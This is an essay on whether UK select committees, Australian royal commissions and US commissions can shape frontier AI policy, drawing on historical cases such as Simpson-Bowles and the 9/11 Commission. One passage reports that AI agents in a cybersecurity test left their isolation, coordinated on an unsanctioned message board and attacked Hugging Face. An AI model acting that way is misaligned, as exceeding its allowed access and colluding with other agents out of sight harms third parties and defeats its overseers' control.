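# Can advisory inquiries and commissions steer frontier AI policy?

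## What advisory inquiries are and what powers they have

An advisory inquiry is an official body that investigates a subject and recommends what a government or legislature should do about it, but cannot make law or issue binding orders on policy. This definition covers the select committees of the UK Parliament, Australia's royal commissions and the temporary panels that Americans often call blue-ribbon commissions. Such bodies have examined terrorist attacks, child abuse in institutions and the finances of pension systems. Some now examine frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them.

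An advisory body cannot carry out its own advice, so it can have influence only through other people, such as ministers, legislators, agency heads or company executives. British, Australian and American bodies differ a good deal in how much information they can compel witnesses to give. They also differ in who chooses the question, which can matter just as much.

### Select committees in the United Kingdom

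A select committee is a group of MPs or members of the House of Lords that examines a government department or a subject and publishes reports on it. The House of Commons set up the present system of departmental committees in 1979. *Select Committee development and reform* (Maer, 2019) traces the system's design to an inquiry by the Commons Procedure Committee, which recommended it in a 1978 report.

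Only backbenchers, meaning members who hold no government post, may sit on a departmental select committee. Each committee has up to 11 members, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, and chooses its own lines of inquiry. Since 2010 MPs have elected most of the chairs by secret ballot, according to the Institute for Government's *Election of select committee chairs and members in the House of Commons*. The parties share the seats. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats when it produced *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety.

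These committees can formally "send for persons, papers and records", but the power is weaker in practice. It does not extend to MPs, peers or ministers, and the Institute for Government's *Select committees* reports that it is generally accepted that committees cannot enforce it. Only the House as a whole can punish someone for contempt, according to the Cabinet Office's guidance for civil servants, *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014). Officials who do appear speak for their ministers and under their direction, and a minister may propose a different official from the one the committee named. Committees therefore rely on goodwill and on the embarrassment a refusal would cause. That pressure can be strong. Amber Rudd had to resign as Home Secretary in April 2018 after she inadvertently misled the Home Affairs Committee.

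A Commons committee lasts as long as the parliament that appointed it. When an election comes, its inquiries stop, and any draft report that members have not yet agreed stays unpublished unless a new committee takes it up. The House of Lords also appoints special inquiry committees, which finish within about a year.

By convention, the government should reply to a select committee report within two months, but no statute requires it. The Cabinet Office guidance, known as the Osmotherly Rules, allows longer for complex reports, but more than six months only in exceptional circumstances. *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010), the government's web page for the rules, lists the October 2014 text as the latest version. The Institute for Government notes that replies often run late. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its AI report on 18 November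 2026, so the ordinary deadline is 18 January 2027.

### Royal commissions in Australia

A royal commission is a temporary inquiry that a national or state government sets up with legal power to summon witnesses and documents. At the national level, the Governor-General, who represents the Crown, creates one by issuing a formal document called letters patent. The Governor-General acts on the government's advice, as the Museum of Australian Democracy's *What is a royal commission* explains, so in practice ministers decide whether to hold one. Ministers also choose the commissioners and write the terms of reference, which set what the inquiry may examine and when it must report. The law sets no qualifications for commissioners, and governments often pick former judges. Prasser (2006), in *Royal Commissions in Australia*, treats royal commissions as instruments of executive government. Select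 committees, by contrast, belong to the legislature.

Under the Royal Commissions Act 1902, as compiled by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel on 28 March 2026, any member of a commission may summon a person to a hearing to testify or bring documents. A member may also demand documents or a written statement by notice, without holding a hearing. Anyone who ignores the summons or notice, or who appears and refuses to answer a relevant question, commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison.

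The defences are narrow. A person may show that the material had nothing to do with the inquiry, or offer a "reasonable excuse", meaning one that a court would accept from its own witnesses. Confidential dealings with a lawyer do not automatically count. Witnesses cannot refuse to answer because the answer would incriminate them, but prosecutors cannot use their statements as evidence against them. An employer who dismisses someone for testifying also commits an offence.

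Some commissions may also ask a judge for a warrant to search premises and seize material. The letters patent must declare the body a "relevant Commission" for this purpose, and it must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone would hide or destroy the material on receiving a summons.

A royal commission cannot give a verdict or change a law. It may pass evidence of possible crimes to the authorities, and its findings may lead to prosecutions, but it ends with a report to the Governor-General, which the government usually tables in Parliament. After that the commission ceases to exist. The government normally publishes a response, but the Australian Government's *About Royal Commissions* says the government of the day decides when. A royal commission therefore has the strongest powers over witnesses but a weaker claim to a prompt response than a British committee that can barely compel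 anyone.

The UK's statutory public inquiries closely resemble royal commissions. A minister sets one up under the Inquiries Act 2005, and its chair can compel evidence, with criminal penalties for people who don't comply. The inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic is an example.

### Commissions in the United States

A US commission is a temporary expert or bipartisan panel that Congress, a president or a governor creates to report on a problem. American law has no general definition of one. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2023) defines a congressional commission by five features: Congress establishes it, it exists for a limited time, it only advises, members of Congress appoint at least some of its members, and it reports to Congress. By that definition, Congress has created more than 160 since 1989, including some set up to plan anniversaries. Presidents create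 others by executive order, as with the Greenspan Commission on Social Security, the federal pension system.

Most commissioners are policy experts, and the leaders of the two parties in Congress usually have a large say in choosing them. When Congress creates a commission, it sets that commission's mandate, size, budget, powers and end date, so these vary widely. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which Congress created in 2002, could issue subpoenas (legally binding demands for testimony or documents). A commission created only by executive order cannot issue them unless Congress grants it that power.

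The United States has no equivalent of the British two-month reply. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a president must tell Congress within a year what he proposes to do about a presidential advisory committee's public recommendations, or why he proposes to do nothing. Congress has no general duty to answer commissions it creates, though it very occasionally puts a commission's proposals on a fast track to a vote.

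Many American bodies called commissions are regulators, so the word "commission" does not show that a body is advisory. A regulator has standing legal authority to apply binding rules to companies, inspect them, and penalise those that break the rules, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does in financial markets. The word "committee" is also ambiguous. Committees of the US Senate and House are legislating committees, which can investigate with subpoenas and can also draft bills and send them to the floor. British select committees cannot advance legislation this way, and separate committees of MPs go through bills line by line.

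### From terms of reference to follow-up

What an inquiry can recommend depends first on its terms of reference. A select committee writes its own and can pursue related subjects as they come up. For example, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report on AI safety drew on its April 2026 hearing about AI, business and the future of the workforce. A royal commission would need new letters patent from the government to widen its remit.

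The inquiry next gathers evidence. A select committee usually invites written submissions and calls some of the contributors to speak in public. A royal commission also uses compulsory notices and sworn testimony, and an American commission may also hold hearings or send its members on field visits. The members of the inquiry then agree a report. Select committee chairs try to get every member to sign, since a unanimous report is more likely to win support across parties.

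The government may reply in a formal paper to Parliament, a letter to the chair or a statement in the chamber. Ministers can accept a recommendation, accept part of it, or reject it. A government *accepts* a recommendation when it says it agrees, and someone *implements* it when they take the recommended action. This distinction matters a great deal when counting successes. Some recommendations need only a change of practice inside an agency. Others need a statute, and implementing them then depends largely on finding a legislative vehicle, a bill already moving through the legislature to which ministers or members can attach the change.

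Standing bodies have an advantage in the last stage, follow-up. A select committee can publish the government's reply with its own comments and take further evidence. Royal commissions and US commissions have disbanded by then, so follow-up is left to anyone who chooses to do it.

The path from recommendation to change can be long, as one proposal about select committees themselves shows. In 2000 the Liaison Committee of the Commons proposed reducing the influence of the whips, the party managers who enforce discipline, over the choice of committee members. As Maer recounts, the government rejected most of the report. A year later, the lists of members proposed to the House for two committees left out their existing chairs, Gwyneth Dunwoody and Donald Anderson. MPs voted the lists down, and both chairs were put back on. Robin Cook, the minister in charge of Commons business, used the revolt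 to revive the reforms through a second committee. The House agreed to most of them, including pay for chairs and more staff, but narrowly rejected the change to nominations, apparently because whips had organised against it despite the promise of a free vote.

A third committee, under the Labour MP Tony Wright, took the matter up after the scandal over MPs' expenses. It proposed that the whole House should elect the chairs and that the parties should choose the other members by secret ballot. The government first put the package forward in a form that a single MP could have blocked by objecting, but gave way under pressure from the opposition and its own backbenchers. The House agreed to elected chairs on 4 March 2010, weeks before an election. The proposal of 2000 would count as a failure in a table of recommendations and replies, even though much of its substance was in force ten years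 later.

### Four kinds of effect

An inquiry can "steer" policy in four ways. It can lead a legislature to pass a law that it would not otherwise have passed, or not in that form. It can also change agency practice, meaning what officials do with the powers they already have. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, could change what it tests for without a new statute. An inquiry may lead a company to change its own conduct, say by publishing safety results it had kept private, because its executives expect hard questions or would rather act before someone forces them to. Finally, an inquiry may change the agenda by drawing ministers and journalists to a subject they had paid little attention to.

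An inquiry can have one of these effects without the others. A government can reject a report whose subject then stays in the news for years, and a company can change its practices even if a bill fails to pass.

None of the four is easy to attribute to an inquiry, either. On 12 October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the UK government would look at how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's protections. If reporting becomes compulsory, anyone who matches recommendations to later laws will credit the committee with an idea that ministers had already raised. But the committee had been questioning witnesses about AI since at least April, and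 ministers may have acted partly with its report in mind, so the dates alone cannot show who influenced whom.

### Who decides frontier AI policy in December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack made it much easier to argue for inquiries, because legislators now had a specific failure to ask about and no assurance of getting answers. The British committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose an incident.

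In the UK, ministers decide frontier AI policy without a statute specific to it. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, noted that the government's legislative programme of May 2026 included no standalone AI bill. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models with developers' permission. It is not a regulator, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as on a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

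The closest thing to a change is an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the security of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Ministers tabled the amendment on 19 October, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the move, describes a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems and sanction those that refuse. The clause would cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relies on its model. This is a real power, but narrower than a law on frontier models as such. A month after the amendment was tabled, the committee still concluded that the UK had no legislative framework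 for frontier AI and no statutory right of access to models.

The United States has no binding federal law on frontier AI safety. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. None has passed. Some states have acted while Congress has not. California enacted a law in September 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a comparable act that December.

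In its *National AI Plan* of December 2025, Australia's federal government chose to rely on existing laws and regulators and to set up its own AI safety institute. It did not go ahead with the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that it had consulted on in 2024.

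## The view that inquiries delay decisions and are then ignored

Many politicians, journalists and scholars think that governments set up inquiries to avoid deciding anything. Harold Wilson, who set up ten royal commissions as British prime minister, said that they "take minutes and waste years". The Institute for Government's *The lost world of royal commissions* treats his remark as the conventional view. Lloyd Cutler, White House counsel to Presidents Carter and Clinton, used to joke about a retiring president who leaves his successor envelopes to open in successive crises. The first advises him to blame his predecessor, and the second advises him to appoint a commission.

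### The argument

The serious version of this view starts with a government's power to decide what an inquiry examines, who sits on it and when it reports. The government can use that power to steer the inquiry away from whatever would embarrass ministers most. In 2004, after American forces failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, President George W. Bush created a commission on the intelligence agencies' work on such weapons. Democrats complained that its mandate left out how his White House had handled the intelligence. Tama concludes in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* that Bush acted mainly to defuse political pressure.

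The political scientist Kenneth Kitts studied five American national security panels, four of which followed a disaster or scandal. According to *Commission the Truth*, Holland's review of his book, Kitts concluded that presidents who appoint commissions tend to care more about protecting themselves than about finding facts. Kitts emphasizes the choice of members. The Pearl Harbor panel consisted of four military men and a Supreme Court justice, and one of the military men was a friend of the Secretary of War.

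Announcing an inquiry also relieves the pressure to act now. A minister can say she takes the matter seriously and answer awkward questions by saying she must not prejudge the findings. A writer in the New Statesman (2025) remarked that nobody ever lost an election by announcing an inquiry. The UK had 17 public inquiries running at the time.

By the time the report comes out, public attention has often moved on. The Institute for Government counts 33 British royal commissions since 1945 that produced a report, and 20 of them took at least two years to produce their first. The Australian news site Crikey argues that royal commissions on policy only postpone difficult decisions until after the next election, when the solutions are no easier to sell. The commissioners have usually disbanded by then too, and the security scholar Daniel Byman compares commissions to bees, which die after stinging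 once.

Nobody has to act on an inquiry's report. The scholar Mark Fenster puts the influence of American commissions somewhere between "marginal" and "nil". In Townhall's *The Bipartisan Commission Ruse*, the columnist Steve Chapman argues that politicians usually know what experts will recommend before they ask, but don't want to do it, and that an inquiry can't make them want to.

On this view, even a minister who sincerely wants advice will wait for the report, because acting earlier would make the inquiry look pointless. While she waits, public anger can fade, and that anger may be the only thing strong enough to overcome an industry lobby or a reluctant treasury.

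### The Simpson-Bowles commission

During the 2008 presidential campaign, Barack Obama mocked his opponent's proposal for a commission on the financial crisis, saying a commission was "Washington-speak for 'we'll get back to you later'". KPBS's *Once A Critic, Obama Now Embraces Commissions* (2010) recalled the line after he had begun creating commissions himself. In February 2010 he set up the National Commission on Fiscal Responsibility and Reform to find a way of controlling the federal debt. It is usually called Simpson-Bowles after its co-chairs, the former Republican senator Alan Simpson and Bill Clinton's former chief of staff Erskine Bowles.

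The commission had 18 members, 12 of them serving members of Congress, and needed the agreement of 14 to send a plan to Congress. Butler and Higashi (2018), in *Redesigning the Budget Process*, explain that the high threshold helped win support for creating the commission, because the panel would deal with taxes and popular benefits. The co-chairs' plan would have cut deficits by $4 trillion by 2020 through spending cuts and extra revenue. In December 2010, 11 members voted for it and 7 against.

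That was a clear majority, but three votes short. The shortfall mattered because House and Senate leaders Nancy Pelosi and Harry Reid had agreed to hold a vote on the commission's recommendations before the end of the year. The opponents included Democrats opposed to benefit cuts and Republicans opposed to tax increases. Paul Ryan, one of the Republicans who voted against the report, criticised Obama at the party's 2012 convention for his weak response to it.

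This is one of the strongest examples for the sceptics. The commission let Obama tell voters in an election year that he was dealing with the debt. It voted a month after the midterm elections, and politicians from both parties then praised its plan without enacting most of it.

Still, the commission probably delayed very little. Republicans and Democrats had failed to agree on taxes and benefits before it existed, and nothing suggests they would have agreed sooner without it. A former director of another presidential commission wrote for the Hoover Institution that eleven votes for such a bold package exceeded all reasonable expectations.

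The plan also had some effect later. Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, notes that 64 senators signed a letter urging Obama to support similar measures, and that Obama's own April 2011 proposals drew heavily on the plan. Butler and Higashi credit the commission with influencing the lower caps on discretionary spending in the Budget Control Act of 2011.

Simpson-Bowles failed partly because of its design. Tama thinks Obama should have appointed respected former members of Congress, who no longer had to answer to their parties. The voting threshold was also a problem. An earlier commission on Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, fell one vote short of the 11 out of 17 it needed to send its plan to Congress on a fast track. Simpson-Bowles is good evidence that a commission cannot settle a dispute between parties that do not want to settle it, but weaker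 evidence that commissions cause delay.

### Aged care in Australia before 2018

Australian aged care gives the sceptics a stronger case. The federal government funds and oversees the sector, and the Aged Care Act 1997 loosened many earlier protections, including rules on staffing. Official bodies examined the results over the next two decades. The Aged Care Royal Commission began work in October 2018, and its staff paper *A history of aged care reviews* covers 18 reviews and inquiries since 1997, according to the Canberra Times' *Governments have failed to fix aged care*. The Conversation's *Despite more than 30 major inquiries, governments still haven't fixed aged care* uses a wider count.

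The same problems kept coming up. Aged care homes had too few trained staff, gave poor care to people with dementia and relied too heavily on sedatives and physical restraints. Regulators were ineffective, and some residents and families were afraid to complain. HelloCare's *Background paper dampens expectations ahead of royal commission's interim report* (2019) matched some of these problems to earlier reports. In 2005, 2011 and 2017, reviewers criticised how complaints were handled. In 2005, 2014 and 2015, Senate committees looked at younger people living in aged care homes, and in 2019 the royal commission still listed this among three matters needing immediate action.

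It was often hard to tell what governments had done with this advice. The Aged Care Royal Commission's staff found that responses could arrive years late and describe what ministers had done "in an almost tangential way" to the recommendations. Some were so opaque that the staff could not tell whether the government meant to carry out a proposal. The *Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety interim report* concluded that the earlier inquiries had had little impact because successive governments failed to act on most of their recommendations.

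The Conversation suggests that governments kept commissioning inquiries without acting on them partly because industry lobbyists diluted proposals for change, and because officials hesitated to close bad homes when the residents needed somewhere to go. When the Earle Haven home closed in July 2019, 68 elderly people had to move to hospitals and other homes. Governments also had few votes to gain from reform. In a survey of nearly 700 voters during a 2020 by-election, 84% said that the system was in crisis, but the issue influenced the vote of fewer than 4%. Crikey adds that serious reform would have been expensive, which put off governments of both parties. Another report was unlikely to remove these obstacles, because none of them came from a lack of information.

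There is also direct evidence of delay. While the royal commission was sitting, the government funded 23,000 more home care packages in its 2020 budget, but put off considering how to fund residential care until the final report in 2021. Providers had been asking for emergency money since 2019.

The commissioners' 148 recommendations, delivered in February 2021, were not simply ignored, though. Parliament passed a new Aged Care Act in 2024. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) calls the Act the most significant achievement of the reforms, but finds that the changes as a whole fall short of the transformation the commissioners envisaged.

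Governments were most resistant on money. Both commissioners proposed a levy to pay for care, and governments introduced neither. The commissioners also recommended abolishing user charges, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Why Royal Commissions so often fail to deliver reform*, but the government increased them in November 2025. After two decades of reviews, a royal commission led to a new statute, but ministers chose which parts of its advice to follow.

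### Congress and AI in 2024

Congress has also studied AI at length but passed little legislation on it. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published an AI roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research. On 17 December 2024 a House task force led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu published a 253-page report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Both groups were made up of legislators, but neither was a legislative committee. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* welcomed the House report and said that legislative action now had to follow.

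Two years later the United States still has no general federal law on AI safety. The House report was poorly timed, coming out about two weeks before a new Congress took over. The task force also left some of the hardest questions open. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collects responses from fifteen experts and organisations. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who liked much of the report, complained that it "completely punts" on what to do about the growing number of state AI laws. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty objected that Congress would be waiting years for the courts to decide whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

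But the lack of a safety law is poor evidence that Congress ignored the task force, which did not ask for one. The task force wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors and Congress to move in small steps. According to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*, the report warned against expecting Congress to pass a law that year that would settle AI policy. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation praised the report for avoiding sweeping mandates. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media thought this restraint left serious and preventable harms unaddressed.

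A better criticism is that the inquiry made inaction easier to defend. After December 2024, a member of Congress who did not want to regulate frontier AI could cite a year of bipartisan work that favoured going slowly.

### How far the argument holds

The claim about control is the weakest part of the argument. It does not apply to select committees, which choose their own subjects, and even a president who picks a commission's members cannot dictate what they write. Lyndon Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission after the 1967 Detroit riots, and its report embarrassed him by implying that his social programmes were not working. Despite the commission's independence and sales of more than two million copies, the report produced no significant change in policy, in Tama's judgement.

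Governments do not always want an inquiry. In *Public Inquiries*, Prasser (2022) describes governments under pressure to appoint them because the public sees inquiries as open, expert and independent. Monash Lens reported that after the killings at Bondi Beach in December 2025, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, resisted calls for a royal commission for several weeks, arguing partly that it would work too slowly. His resistance suggests that royal commissions are not simply a convenient way to delay decisions.

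Whether an inquiry causes delay depends on what would have happened without it. When the Australian government postponed funding for residential care, it looks like a real delay, because ministers were considering a budget and providers were asking for money. In other cases, no decision was imminent.

Amy Zegart, who analysed 20 years of presidential commissions, is more sympathetic to the politicians who use them. She told NPR that a president always has too many problems and too little time, so there is some value in being able to get back to people later. She also said that presidents turn to commissions more when the existing bureaucracy cannot solve a problem. A commission can therefore be useful to a president without changing policy, and counting enacted recommendations would not measure that benefit. But Zegart also called commissions "almost worthless" in terms of policy impact.

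Governments sometimes act later on reports they first ignored. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years, and the new administration largely ignored it. After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman based a bill on the commission's main proposal, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. Such a delayed response comes too late when the advice was meant to prevent the disaster, as advice on frontier AI often is.

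Governments have no duty to act on an advisory inquiry's report, but they still act on some. In Britain, the Royal Commission on Criminal Procedure directly influenced a 1984 law on police powers and the creation of the Crown Prosecution Service. Thomas Wolanin traced the official response to 99 American commissions and found that the executive or Congress acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them.

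Chapman would reply that governments adopt only what they already wanted, so the inquiry adds nothing. Bush's commission on weapons intelligence is a good test of this claim because sceptics expected little from it. Within a year of its report, the FBI had a new national security branch, which its director had opposed, and the Justice Department had a new national security division. Officials told Tama that neither change would have happened without the commission.

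*Royal commissions are often used to buy time, not create change* (2026), an Australian opinion piece, reports that governments carry out royal commissions' advice no more often than advice from departmental reviews or parliamentary committees. It quotes Prasser as saying that royal commissions work best against "a deficit of legitimacy rather than a deficit of information". Such a deficit of legitimacy arises when the public no longer trusts the state to investigate itself. By 2018, for example, the problems in aged care were already well documented, but a royal commission could still help by making the evidence public with an authority that ministers found hard to dismiss.

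Frontier AI has both kinds of problem. Companies know things about their models that legislators do not, and the public may reasonably doubt a company's own account of an incident such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. By Prasser's reasoning, another general survey of what an AI law might contain would add little, but an independent investigation of a particular failure could add much more.

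## The view that a credible commission can break a deadlock after a shock

The political scientist Jordan Tama agrees with the sceptics that politicians often appoint commissions to escape criticism, but he finds that many of these commissions change policy anyway. He separates crisis commissions, which presidents or Congress create in response to a disaster or scandal, from agenda commissions, which they create in calmer times to advance a policy goal. He finds that crisis commissions are more successful, even though the creators of agenda commissions want something to change. After a disaster, politicians need a plan, and a commission can offer one that both parties find acceptable.

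### How Tama measured influence

Tama examined all 51 American national security commissions that reported between January 1981, when Ronald Reagan took office, and the end of 2006. He counted only temporary, purely advisory panels that included at least one private citizen and had no more than four years to report. He left out the commissions that list military bases to close, because the president and Congress must accept or reject each list whole, which gives those commissions more than advisory power.

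Tama measured influence by checking whether the government wholly or partly adopted a commission's main proposals within two years, and by interviewing 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, who rated a commission's effect on policy from one (none) to five (very large). The median commission scored 2.95, according to the reviews of Tama's book in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012). The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 panel on the assignment of women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

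In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), the statistical chapter of his book, Tama tested his predictions that a commission would have more effect if it responded to a crisis, if the executive branch rather than Congress created it, and if it had a narrow mandate. The evidence supported all three. He later extended the data to January 2009 and released them as *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013), so that other researchers could check the work.

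Tama's ratings are the least reliable part of his evidence. He had a median of six interviews per commission, and for some he had only two. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, thinks two of the scores look wrong. Paul Bremer's commission on terrorism scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its principal proposals in the next 18 months. The Aspin-Brown Commission, which studied the intelligence agencies in 1995 and 1996, scored only 2.78, although Johnson credits it with several quiet changes inside the agencies. Johnson is hardly neutral, since he worked for that commission's first chairman, but most of Tama's interviewees weren't neutral either. People who spend a year on a commission have some reason to believe that it mattered.

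Tama also sets a fairly low bar for success. He counts a commission as influential if it persuades the government to adopt a reform, even if the reform later works badly or officials never carry it out in full, because commissions have usually disbanded by then. Amy Zegart, who looked at whether agencies implemented proposals, found that the intelligence commissions of the 1990s achieved very little. Tama replies that the decade also lacked a major crisis to help them.

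A harder problem is that crises cause reforms with or without commissions, so crisis commissions will look influential even if they add nothing. Statistics on 51 commissions cannot fully settle this, so much depends on the case studies. One useful pair followed al-Qaeda's bombing of two American embassies in Africa in August 1998. A State Department panel led to more money for embassy security, while Bremer's commission, which Congress created after the same bombings, initially changed nothing. Both groups followed the same shock, so something about the commissions themselves must have mattered, although money for safer embassies was also a much easier request.

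### How a report can move lawmakers

Tama starts from how hard it normally is to make changes in Washington. Most major bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes, agencies defend their jurisdiction, and interest groups defend the rules that suit them. A disaster makes the existing arrangements unpopular. Politicians then want to fix something, but they often don't know or can't agree on what to fix.

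A commission can help at this point because its members are usually well-known figures from both parties who have left office, so they have less reason to worry about the next election. Tama thinks this political credibility usually matters more than specialist knowledge. Tama also describes how such people form bonds across party lines when they spend dozens of hours together in private. Slade Gorton, a Republican on the 9/11 Commission, recalled that "the associations inside the group became more important than those outside". When the attorney general, John Ashcroft, blamed the Democratic commissioner Jamie Gorelick for earlier failures, her Republican colleagues defended her with particular vigour.

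Commissioners also have a selfish reason to agree, because dissent mostly damages their group's only source of influence. A senator who breaks with a committee, by contrast, gets publicity and can still influence policy in other ways. More than two-thirds of the commissions Tama studied produced unanimous reports.

A unanimous report gives politicians what Tama calls a focal point, an option that people with different preferences can settle on because it stands out. Lawmakers can back it without seeming to give in to the other party. The Greenspan Commission helped the Reagan White House and Democrats in Congress compromise in this way in 1983, when Social Security was about to run short of money. The Simpson-Bowles commission had neither a unanimous report nor an imminent shortfall.

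A commission's proposals need not be new. The idea of a single director over all the American intelligence agencies goes back at least to a 1971 report, but it gained political momentum only when the 9/11 Commission endorsed it. According to Tama, a commission in such cases gives bipartisan credibility to an idea that others had already worked out.

Somebody in power still has to act on the report. After his commission on weapons intelligence reported in 2005, President Bush ordered agency heads to send their plans for each proposal to his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend. She met with them repeatedly and pushed them on the proposals they disliked. In Congress, commissioners may have to find and encourage a champion themselves. Harold Brown of the Aspin-Brown Commission said that a proposal needs a "full-court press" to get through Congress, and admitted that his commission had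 not made one.

All of this has to happen before public attention fades. That helps explain why commissions created by presidents tend to do better than those created by Congress, which takes longer to pass a law and choose the members.

### Hart-Rudman and the 9/11 Commission

The two commissions that best illustrate the theory dealt with much the same danger. Bill Clinton and the Republican Speaker of the House, Newt Gingrich, launched the Hart-Rudman Commission in 1998 to review all of American national security. Its seven Democrats and seven Republicans worked for two and a half years on a budget of about $10 million. They published their final report, the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century's *Road Map for National Security* (2001), on 31 January 2001, eleven days after George W. Bush took office.

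All fourteen members endorsed its 50 recommendations. They warned of an attack on American soil and proposed a National Homeland Security Agency, built around the federal disaster agency FEMA, that would take in the Coast Guard, Customs Service and Border Patrol. They also asked Congress to put homeland security under a single committee in each house.

Hardly anyone noticed the report. None of the television networks' evening news programmes covered its conclusions, according to Brookings' *Rudman-Hart Commission Warns of Terrorist Attack*. Congress held about half a dozen short hearings that touched on it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* describes one in April 2001 that only two of the subcommittee's senators attended. Rudman told them experts had warned him that "you will never have people understand it until it happens".

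The commissioners tried to win support for their proposals. In Salon's *We predicted it* (2001), published two days after the attacks of 11 September, Hart recalled that the commission had won a six-month extension to lobby for its plan. He had spent 90 minutes with the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, and an hour with the secretary of state, Colin Powell. Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a bill to create the new agency in March. But in May, Bush asked Vice President Dick Cheney to study domestic terrorism afresh and left FEMA in charge of coordination. Hart said this stopped progress in Congress. Cheney's group did not start serious work until just before the attacks.

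Rudman thought that adopting every recommendation in January would probably not have prevented the attacks, because there was too little time. But because the government didn't act, it lost eight months of planning, and Congress had to design the Department of Homeland Security in the middle of a crisis. A congressional aide told Tama that "if the commission hadn't existed, the department wouldn't exist," and Tama agrees.

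Congress created the 9/11 Commission more than a year after the attacks, with five members from each party, none of them in public office. According to The New York Review of Books, the Bush White House at first denied it enough money, opposed giving it more time and withheld documents. Even so, it published a unanimous report in July 2004, which became a bestseller. The commission found that government agencies had missed the plot partly because they did not share information, and it proposed a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism centre.

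Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees initially opposed these changes. In August, three representatives of victims' families spoke at a Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 108-708*, 2004). The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee then unanimously approved a bill by its Republican chair, Susan Collins, and its senior Democrat, Joseph Lieberman. The White House supported the bill by the time it reached the Senate floor, as the committee announced in *9/11 Commissioners, 9/11 Families, White House & House Intel Leaders Support Collins-Lieberman* (2004).

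The bill then stalled in negotiations with the House. On 27 October, six days before the presidential election, the Family Steering Committee (2004), a group of victims' relatives, said that politicians had squandered the chance for reform. It blamed five House Republican negotiators by name, along with Speaker Dennis Hastert and Bush. Congress passed a version after the election, and Bush signed it in December as the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. Laurie West Van Hook, a historian at the office the Act created, writes that the law "almost never happened".

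### Why the outcomes differed

The obvious difference is that nearly 3,000 people had died in the September 11 attacks. In early 2001 a member of Congress could ignore Hart-Rudman without political consequences, but by 2004 few politicians wanted to defend the old arrangements in public.

The 9/11 attacks alone did not produce the 2004 law. The House and Senate intelligence committees had already run a joint inquiry into the same failures, but members split along party lines over who was to blame, and some wrote harsh dissents. Their proposals attracted little public support. Only the 9/11 Commission was unanimous and also followed a shock. The joint inquiry was divided, and the Hart-Rudman commission, though unanimous, did not follow a shock. These three cases differed in other ways too, but the comparison fits Tama's account better than the idea that disasters produce reforms on their own.

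The families also mattered, because they had campaigned for the commission's creation and kept up the pressure when the bill got into trouble. The Family Steering Committee (2005) credited the law to relatives, commissioners, the bill's sponsors, the press, and members of the public who had written or called. Hart-Rudman had no such group behind it because the attack it predicted had not yet happened.

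The effect of the election is less clear. The commission reported a little over three months before the vote, and the timing plausibly helped to change Bush's mind. But the House negotiators let election day pass without a deal, and Congress acted after the electoral pressure had gone.

Campaigning is a weaker explanation than it first appears, since Hart and Rudman had lobbied too, although the 9/11 commissioners had a far larger audience and campaigned for longer. When the commission closed in August 2004, its chairman Thomas Kean and vice chairman Lee Hamilton, who had also served on Hart-Rudman, opened a small private office to press for their 41 recommendations. Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006) describes the office's aim as keeping up public demand for reform.

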